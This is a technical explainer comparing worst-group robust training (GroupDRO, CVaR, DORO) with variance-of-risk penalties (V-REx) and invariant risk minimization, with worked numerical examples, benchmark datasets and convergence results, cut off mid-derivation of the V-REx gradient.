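# Minimizing the worst group's risk versus penalizing differences in risk between environments

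## Training on several environments: average, worst-case and equal risk

A supervised machine-learning model learns from examples to predict a label from an input, such as the species of a bird from a photograph. Training data often come from several sources that differ, such as hospitals, countries, cameras or years. A model can do well on the data as a whole but badly on one source, or do well on every source in the training data but fail on a new one. Two families of training objectives address these failures. One minimizes the error on the source or subgroup where it is highest, and the other pushes the errors on all sources or subgroups toward the same value.

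A *loss* function scores a single prediction against the true label, with lower numbers for better predictions. An *environment* is one of the known sources or conditions from which training data come, and each environment has its own probability distribution $P_e$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$. The *risk* of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

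The standard way to train is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which minimizes the average loss over all the training examples, so environments with more examples carry more weight. Some authors instead define ERM with equal weights for the environments. The two objectives differ when the environments have different numbers of examples.

ERM uses any feature that lowers the average risk, whether or not the feature will remain useful. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates this with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape, but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach. The landscape is a *spurious feature*: its relation to the label holds in the training data but can change elsewhere. An *invariant predictor* relies only on relations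 to the label that stay the same across environments, here the shape of the animal. Comparing environments gives some evidence about which features are spurious. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in pasture and 90% in another's, the link between cow and pasture is strong but unstable, and pooling and shuffling the photographs would hide that difference.

### Ranking the same predictors three ways

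Take three environments of equal size and three candidate predictors, with invented risks:

| Predictor | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Average risk | Largest risk | Variance of risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.047 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

ERM selects A, which has the lowest average risk, followed by B and then C. Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) selects B, which has the lowest worst-case risk, followed by C and then A. Ranking by the variance of the risks puts C first, then B, then A.

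A predictor can have equal risk in every environment by being equally bad in all of them, so practical methods keep the average risk in the objective. Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), for example, minimizes the mean risk plus β times the variance of the risks. With these numbers, it selects A for β below about 2.2, B for β between about 2.2 and 60, and C for β above 60. The result of penalizing differences in risk therefore depends on the strength of the penalty, and a moderate penalty can select the same predictor as minimizing the worst-case risk.

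The sizes of the environments affect only ERM. If environment 3 held 80% of the examples and the other two 10% each, the average losses would be 0.51, 0.435 and 0.50, and ERM would select B as well.

### What will the new data look like?

None of the three rankings is correct in general. Which one to use depends on what the designer expects after deployment. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep-learning theory, distinguishes two cases. In the first, the known parts of the data may appear in different proportions. In the second, a nuisance correlation may change while the underlying rule stays the same.

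In the first case, the designer is unsure which mixture of these groups the model will meet. The risk on a mixture is the weighted average of the risks on its parts, so it can never exceed the largest of them. Predictor B therefore guarantees a risk of at most 0.45 on any mixture of the three environments, and neither A nor C guarantees a risk that low. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) build GroupDRO on this fact in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They treat every mixture of the known groups as a possible test distribution, and the worst mixture always puts all its weight on a single group.

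In the second case, the question is which relations will hold under a change larger than any in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) assumes that the training environments show the *kind* of change to expect but not its size. Risk is linear in the data distribution, so if a new environment continues the line from environment 1 through environment 3 by the same distance again, its risk is $R_3 + (R_3 - R_1)$. This gives 1.10 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.50 for C. B's guarantee no longer holds, and C has the lowest risk once the extra step exceeds half the original distance.

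The new environment gives environment 3 a weight of 2 and environment 1 a weight of −1. These weights sum to one, but an ordinary mixture cannot have a negative weight. Krueger and colleagues point out that negative weights can produce negative "probabilities" for some inputs, so some of what the method guards against cannot occur. Both kinds of guarantee also fail when future data are unrelated to the way the training data were partitioned. Zhao notes that GroupDRO cannot protect a group that is missing from the training data, and if the split is arbitrary, a robust objective may optimize the wrong thing.

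### Four datasets

Colored MNIST is the standard small test of the second question. Arjovsky and colleagues made it from MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, in three steps:

- They give digits 0–4 the label 0 and digits 5–9 the label 1.
- They flip each label with probability 25%, so that no rule based on shape can be right more than about 75% of the time.
- They colour each digit red or green so that the colour agrees with the final, noisy label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

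Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does in training, but very badly at test. *Fishr* (2021) notes that a predictor that ignores colour would score 75% at test. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the problem to two input bits, one for shape and one for colour, with the same noise rates. This version keeps the conflict between training and test and allows exact calculation.

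The test environment lies on the line through the two training environments, but far outside the segment between them. Eight times the 80% environment minus seven times the 90% environment gives an agreement of 10%. This combination is a valid probability distribution even though one of its weights is negative.

The other three datasets have a label and a single named spurious attribute, and Sagawa and colleagues put all three into the form that later work took up:

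| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | entailed, neutral or contradictory | negation word present or absent | 206,175 | 1,521 entailed pairs with negation |

Sagawa and colleagues made the artificial Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another, with 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. They balanced the backgrounds in the validation and test sets because there would otherwise be too few images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. Their "average accuracy" is therefore reweighted to match the training proportions. They acknowledge that balancing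 also gave them a cleaner validation set for tuning than a practitioner would normally have.

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences tended to use words such as "never" and "nothing" for contradictions, so a model can predict the label from a negation word alone.

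### Groups and environments

In these three datasets, a *group* is one combination of label and spurious attribute, such as waterbirds on land. Splitting the data by source instead gives environments, each of which normally contains all the combinations in its own proportions.

How the training data are divided can change which rule a worst-case objective selects. In Colored MNIST, a rule that reads only the colour errs on 10% of images in one training environment and 20% in the other, while a rule that reads only the shape errs on 25% in both. Minimizing the worst environment's error therefore selects colour, which then fails on 90% of the test images. If the same training images are instead divided into four groups by label and colour, the colour rule makes no errors in the two groups where colour and label agree and gets every image wrong in the other two. The shape rule errs on about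 25% of images in all four groups, so minimizing the worst group's error selects shape. Penalizing the variance of the errors favours shape under either division, but much more weakly between environments, where the colour rule's error rates differ by only 10 percentage points.

This is because all three environments, including the test environment, are mixtures of the same four groups. The reversal at test is a reweighting of those groups, with 90% of the weight on the ones where colour and label disagree, but it is an extrapolation from the training environments. Whether a shift counts as reweighting or extrapolation therefore depends partly on how the data are divided.

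Groups seem preferable to environments, but they require more information. Someone has to know the spurious attribute in advance and record it for every training example, although the model does not need it at test time. Defining environments requires only a record of where the data came from. Groups can also be very small, as the 56 waterbirds show, and a coarse grouping can hide poor performance on part of a group. Still, GroupDRO seems to work even when the groups are somewhat imprecise. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with the attribute "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, GroupDRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% using the true attribute and 37.8% for ERM.

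Groups suit invariance methods less well. In the group of waterbirds on land, every label is "waterbird", so the best rule is to always give that answer, and there is no relation between features and label to compare with other groups. Arjovsky and colleagues warn more generally that splitting a dataset on arbitrary variables can introduce spurious correlations and destroy the invariance one is looking for. A variance penalty needs only the risks, so one can still compute it over groups, but it then serves more to promote parity between subpopulations. Krueger and colleagues note that fairness research has proposed equal risk for groups such as men and women as a goal in itself, whereas their own work uses equal risk as a means of generalizing to new environments.

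### Where the two objectives came from

An early worst-case method was developed for regression. In *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data* (2014; journal version 2015), Meinshausen and Bühlmann forecast the euro–dollar exchange rate one minute ahead from 60 variables. Despite more than half a million training observations, ordinary least squares did well only early in the training period, then got worse, and did much worse on later data. Their alternative, maximin regression, divides the observations into groups and maximizes the explained variance in the worst group. This measures risk relative to always predicting zero, so it is not quite the raw risk that GroupDRO uses.

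Their small example has one variable whose effect is always 1 and another whose effect ranges evenly from −4 to 6. Pooled regression gives the second variable its average effect, 1, while maximin regression gives it zero because the sign of its effect varies. A worst-case objective can thus discard an unstable feature, at least when its effect changes sign within the training data. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) describes the resulting model as group distributionally robust.

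In machine learning, Hu and colleagues proposed GroupDRO in 2018 to handle changes in label frequency, and Oren and colleagues used it in 2019 for language models whose text comes from shifting sources. Later that year, Sagawa and colleagues applied it to large neural-network classifiers, using known spurious attributes to define the groups.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann also contributed to the other line of work. In 2016, with Jonas Peters, they introduced invariant causal prediction, a method for finding which input variables cause the label. It searches for a set of variables such that regressing the label on them leaves residuals with the same distribution in every environment. The search grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the method assumes that each variable has a causal meaning, which single pixels lack. Invariant risk minimization, proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues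 in 2019, instead learns a representation of the input and requires the same final classifier to be optimal on top of it in every environment.

They also argued against the worst-case approach. Under regularity conditions, a predictor that minimizes the largest training risk is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. In their regression example, using the spurious variable lowers every such average.

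Risk extrapolation followed in 2020 with the simpler requirement that risks be equal across environments. Krueger and colleagues started from GroupDRO's worst-case objective and allowed the environment weights to be negative, down to a limit, which gives minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx). They also proposed V-REx, a simpler variant that penalizes the variance of the risks across environments.

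## Minimizing the worst group or the worst tail

GroupDRO belongs to a larger family of methods called distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which look for the decision that does best under the worst probability distribution in some set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newspaper seller who must order stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. For a model with parameters $\theta$ the general problem is

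$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} \; R_Q(\theta)$$

where $R_Q(\theta)$ is the model's expected loss under the distribution $Q$, and the *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{U}$ contains the test distributions the designer wants to guard against. A common choice is every distribution within a certain distance of the training distribution. This covers a great many shifts, including implausible ones, and the resulting model can be too pessimistic. GroupDRO restricts the set to mixtures of $m$ known groups with risks $R_1,\dots,R_m$:

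$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q\in\Delta_m} \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g R_g(\theta)$$

Here $\Delta_m$ is the set of weight vectors whose entries are nonnegative and sum to one.

For a fixed model, the weighted sum of group risks is linear in the weights, so moving weight from a lower-risk group to the group with the largest risk increases the sum. The worst mixture therefore puts all its weight on the group with the largest risk, and the inner maximum equals $\max_g R_g(\theta)$. For group risks of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60, equal weights give 0.30, weights of (0, 0.5, 0.5) give 0.40, and (0, 0, 1) gives 0.60. When two groups tie for the largest risk, any split of the weight between them gives the same value. Ties are common at the GroupDRO solution because lowering the worst group's risk often raises another's until the two are equal.

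### The online algorithm

One could train by computing every group's risk at each step and following the gradient of the largest. This needs a full pass through the data for each update, and the identity of the worst group can flip from one step to the next. An earlier method by Oren and colleagues (2019) picked the group with the worst average loss at each iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group and changes the weights gradually. Each step has four parts:

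1. Draw a group $g$ uniformly at random, then draw an example $(x,y)$ from that group.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;(x,y)))$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Move the parameters against the gradient, scaled by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla\ell(\theta;(x,y))$.

The second part is a form of gradient ascent, since the derivative of $\sum_g q_g R_g$ with respect to $q_g$ is $R_g$. The exponential keeps every weight positive. Its effect compounds across updates, so a group whose loss stays high soon dominates the parameter updates.

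A toy problem shows the updates at work. Suppose the model outputs the same number $\theta$ for every input and the loss is the squared error. The correct answer is 0 in group A, which has 90% of the data, and 1 in group B, which has the other 10%. The risks are then $R_A=\theta^2$ and $R_B=(1-\theta)^2$. ERM settles at $\theta=0.1$, with risks of 0.01 and 0.81. The GroupDRO solution is $\theta=0.5$, where both risks are 0.25. Starting from the ERM solution with equal weights, $\eta_q=1$ and $\eta_\theta=0.2$, suppose that the first draw comes from B and the second from A:

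| Step | Group drawn | Loss | New weights (A, B) | Gradient of the loss | New θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.500, 0.500 | – | 0.100 |
| 1 | B | 0.810 | 0.308, 0.692 | −1.800 | 0.349 |
| 2 | A | 0.122 | 0.334, 0.666 | 0.698 | 0.302 |

In the first step, B's weight grows from 0.5 to 0.5 × e^0.81 = 1.124. Dividing by the new total of 1.624 gives 0.692, and θ then rises by 0.2 × 0.692 × 1.8 = 0.249. The second step moves θ back towards A's answer, but less than a fifth as far, because A has a smaller gradient and a smaller weight. After two steps, the worst-group risk falls from 0.81 to 0.49, while A's risk rises from 0.01 to 0.09.

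In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use small batches of examples and add momentum to the parameter updates. For the same number of passes through the data, their run time is within 5% of that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, because computing losses and gradients takes most of the time in both.

### How fast it converges

The convergence guarantee concerns the average of the parameters over all $T$ steps, not the final value. In the toy problem, once θ passes 0.5, group A has the higher risk, its weight starts to grow and θ eventually turns back. The weights and parameters can circle the solution in this way for a long time, and averaging cancels much of the motion. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the gap between the worst-group risk of the averaged parameters and the lowest worst-group risk that any allowed parameters achieve. Then

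$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \;\le\; \frac{2m}{\sqrt{T}}\,\sqrt{10\,(D^2G^2 + K^2\log m)}$$

where $D$, $G$ and $K$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. The error bound shrinks as $O(1/\sqrt{T})$, so halving it takes four times as many steps.

The factor $m$ comes from the sampling. Each step uses an example from only one of the $m$ groups, so an unbiased estimate of that group's risk is the observed loss multiplied by $m$, and the estimates become noisier as groups are added. The number of steps the bound requires for a given accuracy therefore grows at least as fast as $m^2$. Going from 4 groups to 64 multiplies that number by between 256 and 768, depending on the other constants. The bound is worst-case, and actual training can be much faster. For instance, the CelebA experiment with the lipstick attribute had 64 groups, and GroupDRO still performed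 well.

The proof applies only when the loss is a convex function of the parameters, as in linear and logistic regression. Neural network losses are not convex in the parameters, so the evidence that the algorithm works for neural networks is empirical. The bound applies to the distribution from which the algorithm draws its examples. If it draws them repeatedly from a fixed training set, the bound covers the worst-group training risk but does not cover the risk on new examples.

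### Can a fixed reweighting do the same job?

In the toy problem, minimizing $\tfrac12\theta^2+\tfrac12(1-\theta)^2$ also gives θ = 0.5. Someone who knew in advance that the right group weights were one half each could therefore have trained on reweighted data instead of running the algorithm.

Sagawa and colleagues show that such weights exist whenever the loss is continuous and convex and the sets of allowed parameters and test distributions are both convex and compact (closed and bounded). Write $h(\theta,q)=\sum_g q_g R_g(\theta)$. Under these conditions it makes no difference whether one minimizes over θ before or after maximizing over q, and there is a *saddle point* $(\theta^*,q^*)$ with

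$$h(\theta^*,q) \;\le\; h(\theta^*,q^*) \;\le\; h(\theta,q^*) \quad\text{for all } \theta \text{ and } q.$$

The left inequality means that $q^*$ is the worst mixture for the model $\theta^*$. The right one means that $\theta^*$ minimizes the average risk under the fixed weights $q^*$.

The GroupDRO solution may not be the only minimizer of the weighted average risk. Suppose two groups have risks θ and 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. GroupDRO selects θ = 0.5, and the corresponding weights are one half each. With those weights, the average risk is 0.5 for every θ, so training on the reweighted data could end at θ = 1, where one group has a risk of 1.

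Finding the weights is harder. Suppose that in the toy problem group B's loss is four times as steep, so that $R_B=4(1-\theta)^2$. The two risks are now equal at θ = 2/3, where both are 0.44, and this point is the minimum of the weighted risk when the weights are 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B. Each example from B then needs 4.5 times the weight of an example from A. The usual rule of weighting groups by the inverse of their frequency would give it nine times the weight, which moves the solution to θ = 0.8 and raises A's risk to 0.64. The right weights depend on the shape of each group's loss near the solution, which is unknown before training.

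Something similar may have happened on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues compared GroupDRO with a baseline that samples all groups equally often. The baseline had a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, below GroupDRO's 77.7% and ERM's 66.4%, apparently because it overemphasized one rare group at the expense of the others. Equal sampling did nearly as well as GroupDRO on the two image datasets, with 88.0% against 91.4% on Waterbirds and 83.3% against 88.9% on CelebA. Those gaps are only about 1.5 to 2 standard errors, and GroupDRO also had an extra setting to tune on these datasets. Most of the evidence that the adaptive weights matter therefore comes from MultiNLI.

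### A case where no reweighting works

Without convexity, suitable weights may not exist at all. Sagawa and colleagues draw a pair of non-convex losses for which the GroupDRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, give an example with explicit formulas. It has a single parameter $w$ and two risks,

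$$C_1(w)=\tanh(1+w)+\epsilon w^2,\qquad C_2(w)=\tanh(1-w)+\epsilon w^2,$$

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, and ε is a small positive number that keeps the minimum at a finite value of $w$. Take ε = 0.01.

The larger of the two risks is $\tanh(1+|w|)+\epsilon w^2$, which is smallest at the GroupDRO solution, $w=0$, where both risks equal 0.76. The slope of $C_1$ there is +0.42 and the slope of $C_2$ is −0.42, so a weighted average is flat only if the weights are equal. But the equally weighted average has a second derivative of about −0.62 at $w=0$, so the point is a local maximum. Minimizing this average moves $w$ to about ±2.76, where the average is only 0.10 but one of the two risks is 1.07. With any other weights, the average has a nonzero slope at $w=0$, so training moves away from that point too.

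In this example, the GroupDRO solution is at least a flat point of some weighted average of the group risks. Słowik and Bottou prove that this always holds when there are finitely many groups and their risks are differentiable, which removes a regularity condition from the earlier result of Arjovsky and colleagues. If no weighted average of the groups' gradients were zero at a local minimum of the worst-case risk, some direction in parameter space would lower every group's risk at once. A small step in that direction would lower the largest risk, which contradicts the point being a local minimum. The result extends to infinite families of distributions under a further condition that prevents probability from escaping to infinity. Bounded data, such as images, always satisfy this condition.

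A modified converse also holds. Any local minimum of a weighted average of the risks is a local minimum of a worst-case problem that subtracts a suitable constant from each risk.

It is unclear how much the distinction between flat points and minima matters for neural networks. In the tanh example, both risks curve downwards at the solution, and so does any average of them. If they curved upwards, the flat point would be a local minimum of the average. Słowik and Bottou note that training in deep learning tends to pass through regions where the loss curves upwards in a few directions and is nearly flat in the rest. They suggest that the problem often disappears in large networks, but acknowledge that a definite claim would need more evidence.

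Their results also support a different way of training, which alternates between fitting a model and adjusting the dataset:

1. Train on the data with the current group weights.
2. Measure each group's risk, and compute new weights proportional to the exponential of the risk.
3. Average these with the weights from all earlier rounds, and repeat until the average stops changing.

The output includes the group weights, so one can inspect the rebalanced dataset that corresponds to the robust model. In a small two-class problem with a linear classifier, ERM had an accuracy of 97% on the majority and 58% on the minority, compared with 83% and 82% for this procedure.

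Słowik and Bottou reject the idea that a worst-case objective is just a way to find the one unbiased dataset, because the equivalent dataset depends on the loss, the choice of groups and what counts as acceptable performance for each group. In *Contextures*, a doctoral thesis on representation learning, Zhai (2025) concludes that generalizing under a change of distribution is extremely hard and that heuristics such as reweighting examples usually do not work as expected.

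### CVaR, between the average and the maximum

GroupDRO considers only the single worst group. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that comes from finance, averages over the worst fraction α instead. For a random loss $L$ it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_{\eta}\;\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}$$

where $(z)_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. The number η acts as a threshold. Raising it slightly adds to the first term, but reduces the second in proportion to the share of losses above the threshold. The two effects balance when that share is α, so the best η separates the worst fraction α from the rest, and the whole expression equals the average loss in that worst fraction.

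The same formula applies to a set of environments if $L$ is the risk of an environment drawn at random. Take four equally likely environments with risks of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. This table gives the value of the expression in braces for several thresholds, with the minimum in the last column:

| α | η = 0.1 | η = 0.2 | η = 0.3 | η = 0.4 | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
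| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At α = 1 the result is the ordinary mean. At α = 0.5 it is the mean of the two worst environments, and at α = 0.25 it is the maximum. When α does not correspond to a whole number of environments, the mean includes only part of one of them. For α = 0.4, the worst 40% consists of all of the environment with risk 0.4 (25% of the total) and three-fifths of the one with risk 0.3 (15% of the total), so the weighted mean is 0.3625.

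CVaR is also a worst case over mixtures of environments. With $n$ equally likely environments, it is the largest weighted average of the risks in which no weight exceeds $1/(\alpha n)$. With four environments and α = 0.5, the cap is one half, so the worst mixture must include at least two environments. At α = 0.25 the cap is 1, which restricts nothing, and the objective becomes GroupDRO. A designer who finds the single worst environment too extreme a target, or its estimated risk too noisy, can raise α to optimize for several bad environments. According to Kuhn and colleagues, CVaR's worst-case form is an instance of a general result from mathematical finance that every risk measure satisfying certain consistency axioms and a technical continuity condition is a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions.

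The threshold form turns the inner maximization into a minimization, so gradient descent can adjust θ and η together. For environments, however, the formula uses $(R_e-\eta)_+$, where $R_e$ is an environment's true risk, and a small batch gives only a noisy estimate of $R_e$. Suppose an environment's true risk and the threshold are both 0.3, and batches estimate the risk as 0.2 or 0.4 with equal probability. The true excess is zero, but the average estimated excess is 0.05. Sagawa and colleagues rule out this approach for GroupDRO because unbiased gradients are hard to obtain, and they update the group weights directly instead.

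### The worst tail of single examples

CVaR can also be taken over individual training examples, which requires no group labels. The objective is then the average loss on the worst fraction α of all examples. This is attractive when nobody has recorded the relevant attribute or knows which attributes matter. Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) made that case for fairness, where the training data may not record demographic groups. They used a related objective, the worst-case loss over all distributions within a given chi-squared distance of the training data. Duchi and Namkoong's *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) studies a family of such objectives that includes the chi-squared version and has CVaR as its limiting case.

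The example-level version offers some protection to unknown groups, and the designer has to know only how small the smallest relevant group might be. If α is no larger than that group's share of the data, every group's risk is at most $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$. For example, measuring risk only on a group that makes up 10% of the data means giving each of its examples ten times its original weight and all the others zero. CVaR at α = 0.1 is the highest risk under any reweighting that multiplies no example's weight by more than ten, so it is at least as high as this group's risk.

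This protection can be very loose. Suppose the four risks of 0.1 to 0.4 are error rates, and each environment supplies a quarter of the examples. Overall, the model gets 25% of the examples wrong. The worst quarter of *environments* has an error rate of 0.4. The worst quarter of *examples* consists entirely of mistakes, so its error rate is 1:

| α | CVaR over environments | CVaR over examples |
|---|---|---|
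| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The example-level worst case gathers the errors from all four environments into an artificial group that matches no real source of data. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) also prove that the chi-squared objective is at least as large as CVaR when its radius is set for the same smallest group, so it can be an even looser upper bound on the worst group's risk.

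### Bias from small batches

When a training algorithm computes CVaR within each batch, the result is too low on average, so training with small batches optimizes a milder objective than intended. Suppose half of all examples have a loss of 1 and half a loss of 0, and take α = 0.5. The true CVaR is 1. In a batch of two, the worst half is the example with the higher loss. That loss is 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, so the average batch estimate is 0.75. The average rises to 0.88 for batches of 10 and 0.96 for batches of 100. With a batch size of one, the estimate is the loss of the single example, and training reduces to ERM.

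The bias arises because each batch has its own best threshold η, and fitting the threshold to each batch separately gives a lower average than using one threshold throughout. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) shows that for losses between 0 and $B$ and batches of $n$ examples, the bias is at most of order $B/\sqrt{\alpha n}$. No better bound is possible in general, because losses that take only two values, as in the example above, can have a bias of this order. The bound shrinks as $\alpha n$, the expected number of tail examples in a batch, grows. At α = 0.01, a batch of 100 contains about one tail example, so the bound is of order $B$ and almost uninformative. If the losses are spread smoothly around the threshold, the bias shrinks much faster, in proportion to $1/n$.

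Keeping a single η as an extra parameter throughout training makes the gradients unbiased but very noisy, since most examples fall below the threshold and contribute nothing to the model's update, while the rest are weighted by $1/\alpha$. For convex losses, this method is known to come within ε of the optimum after on the order of $1/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ gradient evaluations. Levy and colleagues reduce this to roughly $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$, about 100 times fewer at α = 0.01, by combining estimates from batches of randomly chosen sizes. They also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

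Their experiments used linear models trained on a mixture of handwritten and typed digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The bias became negligible with batches as small as 10, and the sophisticated estimator did worse than ordinary batches because of its higher variance. Both kinds of estimator needed between 9 and 36 times fewer gradient evaluations than methods that use the full dataset at every step. Batch bias therefore seems a smaller obstacle than the worst-case theory suggests, at least for linear models.

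### Outliers and wrong labels

An objective that concentrates on the examples with the highest losses also concentrates on bad data. If 5% of the labels are wrong and α is 0.1, up to half of the worst tail may be mislabelled, and a model can lower its loss on those examples only by learning the wrong answers.

Zhai and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. They trained a small neural network with ERM, CVaR and the chi-squared objective, and measured average accuracy and accuracy on the worst of four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. The two robust methods did worse than ERM on both measures, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Their losses fell steadily, so the optimization seemed to be working.

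To remove suspected outliers, the researchers then trained a model with ERM, deleted the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this five times. On the remaining 4,049 examples, the robust methods became stable and performed well. When they flipped 20% of the labels in this cleaned dataset, ERM performed only slightly worse, while both robust methods deteriorated badly.

The label-flipping experiment is the stronger evidence because the researchers knew that the labels were wrong. Deleting high-loss examples may also remove difficult but correctly labelled ones, including members of the minority groups the method is supposed to help. The researchers acknowledge that their procedure cannot separate outliers perfectly.

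DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization) is meant to make CVaR and the chi-squared objective less sensitive to outliers, but like them it relies on losses to select or weight examples. In each batch, it discards a fraction ε of the examples with the highest losses and applies one of these objectives to the rest. This improved performance and stability on the original COMPAS data. However, the user has to choose ε without knowing the true share of bad data. If ε is too small, outliers remain in the tail, and if it is too large, DORO can discard much of a small group. Without group labels or some other information, the user cannot tell from a high loss whether an example is mislabelled or belongs to a neglected minority.

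### When the worst tail leads back to ERM

The most basic limitation of the example-level version concerns classification accuracy. Under the *0-1 loss*, each example costs 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. If a classifier's error rate is below α, the worst fraction α contains all of its mistakes plus some correct answers, and the average loss there is the error rate divided by α. If the error rate is α or higher, the worst tail contains nothing but mistakes. Therefore

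$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\text{error rate}}{\alpha}\Big\}$$

as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, point out. The formula reproduces the example-level column of the table above. It also means that CVaR never falls when the average error rises, so a classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest possible CVaR. Minimizing the worst tail cannot improve on ERM by this measure.

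Hu and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2018 for worst cases over all distributions within a given *f-divergence* of the training data, a class of distance measures that includes the chi-squared divergence. The two objectives have exactly the same minimizers only if the best achievable error rate is below α or, in Hu and colleagues' version, if the worst-case loss is below 1. Otherwise the worst-case objective may have the same value for classifiers with different error rates. At α = 0.1, for example, classifiers with error rates of 15% and 40% both have a CVaR of 1.

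The results also apply only to the 0-1 loss. Neural networks train on smoother substitutes such as cross-entropy, which penalizes a confident mistake more than a less confident one. Minimizing the CVaR of cross-entropy can produce a different classifier than ERM does. That classifier may do better on some real group, but its 0-1 CVaR on the training data cannot be lower than that of the classifier with the fewest training errors.

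A further condition is that the classifier is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same input. Zhai and colleagues avoid the problem by dropping this condition. If five classifiers each have 90% accuracy and their mistakes do not overlap, at least four of the five are right on every example. Each one alone has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1. If the system picks one of the five at random for each prediction, no example has an expected loss above 0.2, and the CVaR falls to 0.2. The average accuracy is still 90%, because randomizing only spreads the mistakes over more examples.

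To build such collections, they adapted boosting, which trains a series of models and gives more weight each time to the examples on which the earlier ones did badly. After training the models, their method computes the probability of choosing each one so as to minimize the CVaR. It achieved better tail performance than deterministic training on four benchmark datasets.

Using group labels avoids the collapse without any randomization. Take two groups of equal size and two classifiers, one with error rates of 0% and 30% and the other with 20% in both groups. The first has the lower average error, 15% against 20%, so ERM selects it. Example-level CVaR at α = 0.5 is also lower for the first, 0.3 against 0.4. GroupDRO selects the second because its worst-group error is 20% rather than 30%. Hu and colleagues likewise avoided their negative result by adding assumptions about which subpopulations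 could appear at test time.

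## Penalizing the variance of risks, and its link to the maximum

V-REx adds a penalty for unequal risks to the average risk. For $m$ environments with risks $R_1,\dots,R_m$ and mean risk $\bar R$, it minimizes

$$J(\theta)=\bar R(\theta)+\beta\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\big(R_e(\theta)-\bar R(\theta)\big)^2$$

At β = 0, this is ERM with equal weights for the environments. As β grows, making the risks equal takes priority over making them low. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues write the first term as the sum of the risks, so dividing their β by $m$ gives the β used here. For example, their β = 100 with two environments corresponds to β = 50.

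They also show that the variance of the risks equals half the average squared difference in risk between pairs of environments. V-REx therefore penalizes every difference in risk between two environments, and a difference twice as large adds four times as much to the penalty.

### Environment weights in the gradient

The gradient shows what the penalty does during training. Differentiating $J$ gives

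$$\nabla J=\frac{1}{m}\sum_e\nabla R_e+\frac{2\beta}{m}\sum_e(R_e-\bar R)(\nabla R_e-\nabla\bar R)$$

The deviations $R_e-\bar R$ sum to zero, so the terms with $\nabla\bar R$ cancel. What remains is a weighted sum of the environment gradients:

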